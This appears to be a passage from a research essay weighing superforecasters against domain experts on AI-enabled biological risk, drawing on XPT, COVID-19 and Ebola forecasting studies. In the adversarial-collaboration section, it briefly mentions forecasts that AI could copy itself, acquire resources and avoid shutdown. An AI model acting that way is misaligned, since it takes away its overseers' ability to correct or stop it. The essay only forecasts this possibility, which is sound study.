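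There is even less evidence on whether generalists can combine knowledge of AI and biology. The surveys on outbreak risk and the estimates for Righetti's model both involved doing so, but there is no outcome to score them against. The closest thing to a scored example is discouraging, because forecasters may have expected too much of novices after AI did so well on the VCT. However, nobody had asked them to use the VCT result to predict how novices would do.

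### The case for generalists

The best-documented skill of superforecasters is calibration: events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration matters here because individual estimates of outbreak risk differ by a factor of hundreds, and anyone combining knowledge of AI and biology into one estimate has to say how uncertain it is. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023) describes a survey on the effects of economic development programmes two to nine years later. Superforecasters' best guesses were about as accurate as those of academics who study such programmes, but their ranges were better. That result is highly relevant to making a combined estimate, though development programmes have little in common with epidemics.

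Generalists also tend to start from base rates, which probably helped the superforecasters come closest to the result of the laboratory trial. Base rates help less when there are no past cases, as with AI-assisted epidemics. Generalists then have to choose a comparison, such as past bioweapon attacks or laboratory accidents, and that choice largely determines their estimate.

Clancy, who works for Open Philanthropy, used the XPT's forecasts to weigh the benefits of faster science against the risk of engineered pandemics. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right, rather than the experts, at about three in four. One of his reasons is that people who think the world is fragile are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. As evidence, he points to an XPT question about disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The third of participants most worried about AI gave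 a 0.14% chance that such a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the least worried third gave 0.01%. AI has nothing to do with volcanoes, so Clancy infers that the more worried participants are pessimistic in general, and that this also affects their forecasts about AI and biology.

The inference is plausible, but people may just differ in how they express very small probabilities. Someone who writes 0.1% for anything extremely unlikely will look pessimistic about every subject. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, acknowledges in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

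Clancy also can't see why people who are too optimistic about catastrophes would do well in forecasting tournaments, since feedback should correct them. But tournaments give almost no feedback on rare events. A forecaster who says 0.01% when the true chance is 1% adds only about 0.0002 to her expected Brier score, so she could make that mistake on every such question and still qualify as a superforecaster.

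His next reason is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy thinks the best predictors may understand their opponents' arguments better. But people often assume that others share their views, so someone who gives 32%, which is unusual even among experts, would predict other people's answers badly whether or not she was right about extinction.

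The experts' record on bioterrorism is too short to show much about their accuracy. For a 2014 report led by Gary Ackerman, who later reviewed Righetti's model, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Clancy added up the estimates and got 1.2 attacks from the low ends of the experts' ranges, 2.75 from the midpoints and 5.4 from the high ends. Apparently one attack occurred. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate, a single attack is about twice as likely when 1.2 are expected as when 2.75 are. That is slight evidence that the experts expected too many attacks. No superforecasters answered the same questions, so it doesn't show that they would have been more accurate.

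Generalists also have less at stake in the field. A biosecurity researcher's funding may depend on people taking the threat seriously, while a virologist may worry about new restrictions on research. Superforecasters have reputations and business interests, but their income doesn't depend on whether biology turns out to be dangerous. Recchia and colleagues also cite Tetlock's finding that the experts who were interviewed most often and advised policymakers most were the most overconfident, so officials may be hearing from the wrong specialists.

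### The case against

In 2022 the superforecasters gave lower probabilities of AI progress than the experts did, and they were less accurate. That gap has mostly closed in surveys since 2025. Generalists can also use AI specialists' forecasts, if good ones are available, instead of making their own, so the objection applies mainly to generalists working alone.

A harder problem is that superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that closed within months. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) analysed five-, ten- and 25-year forecasts from 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

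The researchers measured accuracy by AUC. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case of proliferation than to a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 25-year nuclear questions, Tetlock and colleagues report 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for generalists. The specialists' lead was larger on the more distant questions, so their knowledge seems to have mattered more over longer horizons.

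Building a biological weapon, like building a nuclear one, takes technical skill as well as a motive, so these results favour specialists, though they aren't decisive. The forecasts predate the tournaments that identified superforecasters, so these generalists did well without having been chosen for their accuracy. AUC also measures only whether people rank cases correctly. A specialist could rank every country correctly and still give probabilities that were ten times too high, an error that matters when estimating the risk of an epidemic.

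Some of the relevant evidence is also secret or too hazardous to publish, such as the private tests of DNA screening that some experts in FRI's 2025 study cited. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out that nobody has the data to compare superforecasters directly with intelligence analysts who had classified information, so the claim that superforecasters have beaten those analysts does not show that generalists can do without such evidence.

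A better reply is that a specialist can share a probability without sharing the reasons for it. FRI did something similar in the XPT when it collected only numbers on the most serious pathogen questions. The drawback is that someone combining the estimates can't tell whether three specialists who say 5% have separate reasons or have all read the same confidential report, and she should be much more confident if their reasons are separate. Numbers without reasons are also hard to act on. Karger says policymakers find it easier to rely on analysts who explain what is driving a risk than on a number from strangers recruited online.

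Finally, generalists depend on what specialists publish. In early 2025, neither generalists nor most virologists could have known AI's scores on the VCT. Only the few people who ran the tests knew them, and an official could ask those people directly. This is a reason to give an integrator access to unpublished results, whether the integrator is a generalist or a virologist.

### Forecasts of epidemics

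Epidemics are the subject closest to AI-enabled biological risk on which researchers have scored large numbers of human forecasts. In Recchia and colleagues' April 2020 survey, experts beat the public on all four questions about COVID-19, so the survey is sometimes cited as evidence that experts forecast better than generalists. The table gives median forecasts for the end of 2020. The outcomes in the last three rows are estimates based on later research.

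| Question | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

Members of the public who were good with numbers made better forecasts, but on most questions they still weren't close to the experts. The public was even more overconfident than the experts, with ranges that contained an average of only 0.5 outcomes out of four, or 0.7 for the most numerate quarter.

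Unlike superforecasters, these members of the public had not been chosen for their accuracy. They had little incentive to be accurate, and some found the instructions hard to follow. The experts may have done well on the death rates simply because they knew the early published estimates, which a practised forecaster would have looked up. Recchia and colleagues say their results don't show that experts without forecasting training would beat people who practise forecasting.

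The experts in the COVID-19 survey weren't much like the biologists in FRI's surveys either. Of the 140, 65 were statisticians, 44 were mathematical modellers and only one was a virologist, with some people in more than one role. They might be better described as numerate people who were following the data closely, as a good superforecaster on this subject would be.

A comparison from the same spring points the other way. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes weekly surveys of American specialists in modelling infectious disease. Metaculus gave its users the same questions at the same time, with 30 hours to answer. On four questions with probabilities for different outcomes, Metaculus reports an average Brier score of 0.30 for its users and 0.66 for the modellers. On four questions that asked for a number, the errors of the median forecasts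 were as follows:

| Question | Modellers | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Total US deaths | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Total deaths in Illinois | 16.9% | 23.3% |
| Total deaths in Louisiana | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Daily new cases in Georgia | 58.4% | 6.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 11.2% |

Most of the gap in the averages comes from the Georgia question. Without it, the averages would be 14.9% for the modellers and 12.8% for Metaculus, and the modellers were closer on two of the three death counts. Metaculus also did the scoring itself, and its headline average leaves out an ambiguous question on which its users did worse than the modellers. With so few questions, the result can easily change. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A quick and crude comparison*, first reported that the experts were ahead and then, after more results came in, that Metaculus was.

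The questions in the table covered a few weeks at most, but Recchia and colleagues also report a longer forecast from the same surveys. In early May 2020 the modellers' median for US deaths by the end of the year was 256,000, and the Metaculus figure was 197,000. The actual number was 379,705. Both forecasts were much too low, but the specialists were closer. One question is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the finding on nuclear weapons that specialists' knowledge matters more over longer periods.

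*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* reviews other studies that compared human forecasts with computer models. Pooled human forecasts beat models on two American flu seasons and on COVID-19 cases in Germany and Poland, but did worse on COVID-19 deaths and on an outbreak of chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. In the COVID-19 studies, the results were much the same when researchers counted only self-described experts, so expertise may add little to forecasts a few weeks ahead. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) also reports that pooled human forecasts often outperformed computer models.

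### What the Ebola experts knew

The most useful study for thinking about an integrator included no generalists. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 experts about an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each month from November 2019 to March 2020, some of them estimated the chance that cases in each health zone would exceed certain numbers. The researchers compared these forecasts with those of two mathematical models.

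The average of the experts' forecasts did about as well as the models. Individual experts often beat the average in a particular month, but none beat it over the whole study. Munday and colleagues also cite a survey of American experts on COVID-19 in which the pooled forecast outperformed every individual. A plain average, though easy to compute, is therefore a demanding standard for a generalist trying to combine experts' knowledge into one estimate.

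The Ebola experts did make errors that an integrator might have corrected. They overestimated how many zones would have at least two cases and underestimated how many would have at least 20. In January they gave the Beni zone no chance of exceeding 20 cases, and it had 22. Someone practised in calibration might have questioned a probability of zero for a place where the disease was already spreading.

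Averaging can also hide what a minority knows. In December the experts could add zones that weren't on the researchers' list. Seven of the ten named Oicha and five named Komanda, but neither zone reached two cases. The two unlisted zones that exceeded two cases were Butembo and Katwa, which only two experts had named. Both experts gave each zone a 50% chance. If they had a good reason, an integrator who asked them about it could have beaten the average. But they may have been lucky, and the integrator would have had to identify them before the cases appeared. In January six of the eight experts named Butembo, and it didn't exceed two cases.

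### Does discussion bring the groups together?

If specialists and generalists came to agree after enough discussion, nobody else would need to combine their views into one estimate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a test of this that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran in April and May 2023. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Its subject was existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

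FRI recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, while the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. The discussion caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

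Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused their disagreement. Both groups also expected AI to become powerful. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

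The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might settle the argument. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI expected the answer to close, on average, only about 5% of the gap.

This was a severe test because FRI chose people who already disagreed strongly. Two groups picked at random would have started closer together and might have agreed more easily. The result shows that a generalist can spend 80 hours on specialists' arguments, understand them and still reject almost all of their conclusion. It doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, since the sceptics had no reason to change their minds if they were right at the start.

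Part of the disagreement was over method. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with several logical steps. This matters for biology because the argument for worrying about uplift has many steps between a test score and an epidemic. A generalist who discounts every long argument will give a low estimate whatever specialists tell her about each step, while one who accepts such arguments too readily may miss a weak step.

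The sceptics said they would change their minds if researchers demonstrated that AI had dangerous abilities. They gave only about a 1% chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from about 0.1% to 1%. Biology is well suited to such demonstrations because researchers can run laboratory trials and publish the results within a year or two. But people may not change their minds as much as they expect to, since estimates of outbreak risk were no higher after AI reportedly matched the virologists.

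### Dependence on one institute

FRI ran the XPT, the 2025 study, the survey on the Active Site trial, LEAP and the adversarial collaboration. Outside FRI, Righetti used some of its survey results and found his superforecasters through it, and most of Clancy's argument for trusting superforecasters rests on XPT data. These sources are therefore less independent than one would expect from their number.

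FRI's founders study superforecasting, and Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, co-wrote both the XPT paper and the adversarial collaboration. Researchers who have built careers on forecasting skill might unintentionally choose questions that reward it, or recruit a stronger group of forecasters than of experts. The adversarial collaboration also had a recruitment problem, because staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the concerned participants, so these were people the funder already knew.

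However, FRI has published several results unfavorable to superforecasters, including their weaker forecasts of AI in the XPT. The main studies have also been peer reviewed, and Tetlock's CV (2025) lists journal versions of both the XPT paper and the adversarial collaboration. Reviewers can check the analysis, but they can't change which questions were asked or who took part.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, objects that FRI's methods make superforecasters look worse than they are. It says FRI's comparison with AI leaves out the team discussion and updating that superforecasters normally do. The objection also applies to the survey on the Active Site trial, because respondents gave only one forecast before learning the result. A panel working for a government would presumably meet more than once.

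### A test that could decide it

A fairly simple experiment could show whether an integrator adds anything. Researchers would first ask specialists for forecasts and short reasons, with anything hazardous removed. They would then randomly divide a pool of superforecasters in two and compare three sets of answers to the same questions:

- the median of superforecasters working without the specialists' estimates
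- the median of superforecasters who have seen the specialists' estimates and reasons
- the plain median of the specialists in the relevant field

Comparing superforecasters who had specialists' help with those who didn't would show how much that help improves a generalist's forecasts. Comparing the aided superforecasters with the specialists' median would show whether a generalist's judgement improves on the specialists' own answers. So far, only the comparison between unaided superforecasters and specialists has much evidence.

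The panels should be the same size, because the median of a large group is usually more accurate than the median of a small one. Both groups of superforecasters should work in teams and have the same time to revise their answers, which would address Good Judgment's objection.

The organisers could make another comparison, without collecting more forecasts, by averaging the answers of the unaided superforecasters and the specialists. If the superforecasters who saw the specialists' estimates did no better than this average, simple averaging could replace them. Showing some specialists the estimates from other fields would also help, because a virologist who has seen the AI researchers' forecasts might combine the two kinds of knowledge as well as any superforecaster.

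The questions would need to cover both AI and biology and have answers within about a year. They could include new models' scores on tests such as the VCT, the success rate on each task in a repeat of the Active Site trial, and the results of authorised checks on DNA screening. Some results should be likely to be higher than people expect, and others lower. Otherwise a group could win just by tending to give low numbers, as the superforecasters may have done on the laboratory trial.

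The experiment would also need a lot of questions. If the difference between two panels' Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the organisers would need about 30 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.1, and about 125 for an advantage of 0.05. Questions about the same trial aren't independent, so the experiment would probably have to run for several years or include other areas of technology.

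The same experiment could test whether forecasters can reason correctly from one step to the next. The organisers could tell half of each panel how well a new model had done on a written test before asking everyone how much the model would help novices in a laboratory. If that half forecast the laboratory result better than the rest, they would have shown that they could.

No experiment can test forecasts about the final step, from laboratory skill to an epidemic. Someone other than FRI should choose the questions, or at least approve them before anyone forecasts. If superforecasters who had seen the specialists' estimates were still no more accurate than the median of those estimates, officials would have little reason to pay for a panel of generalists on questions like these.
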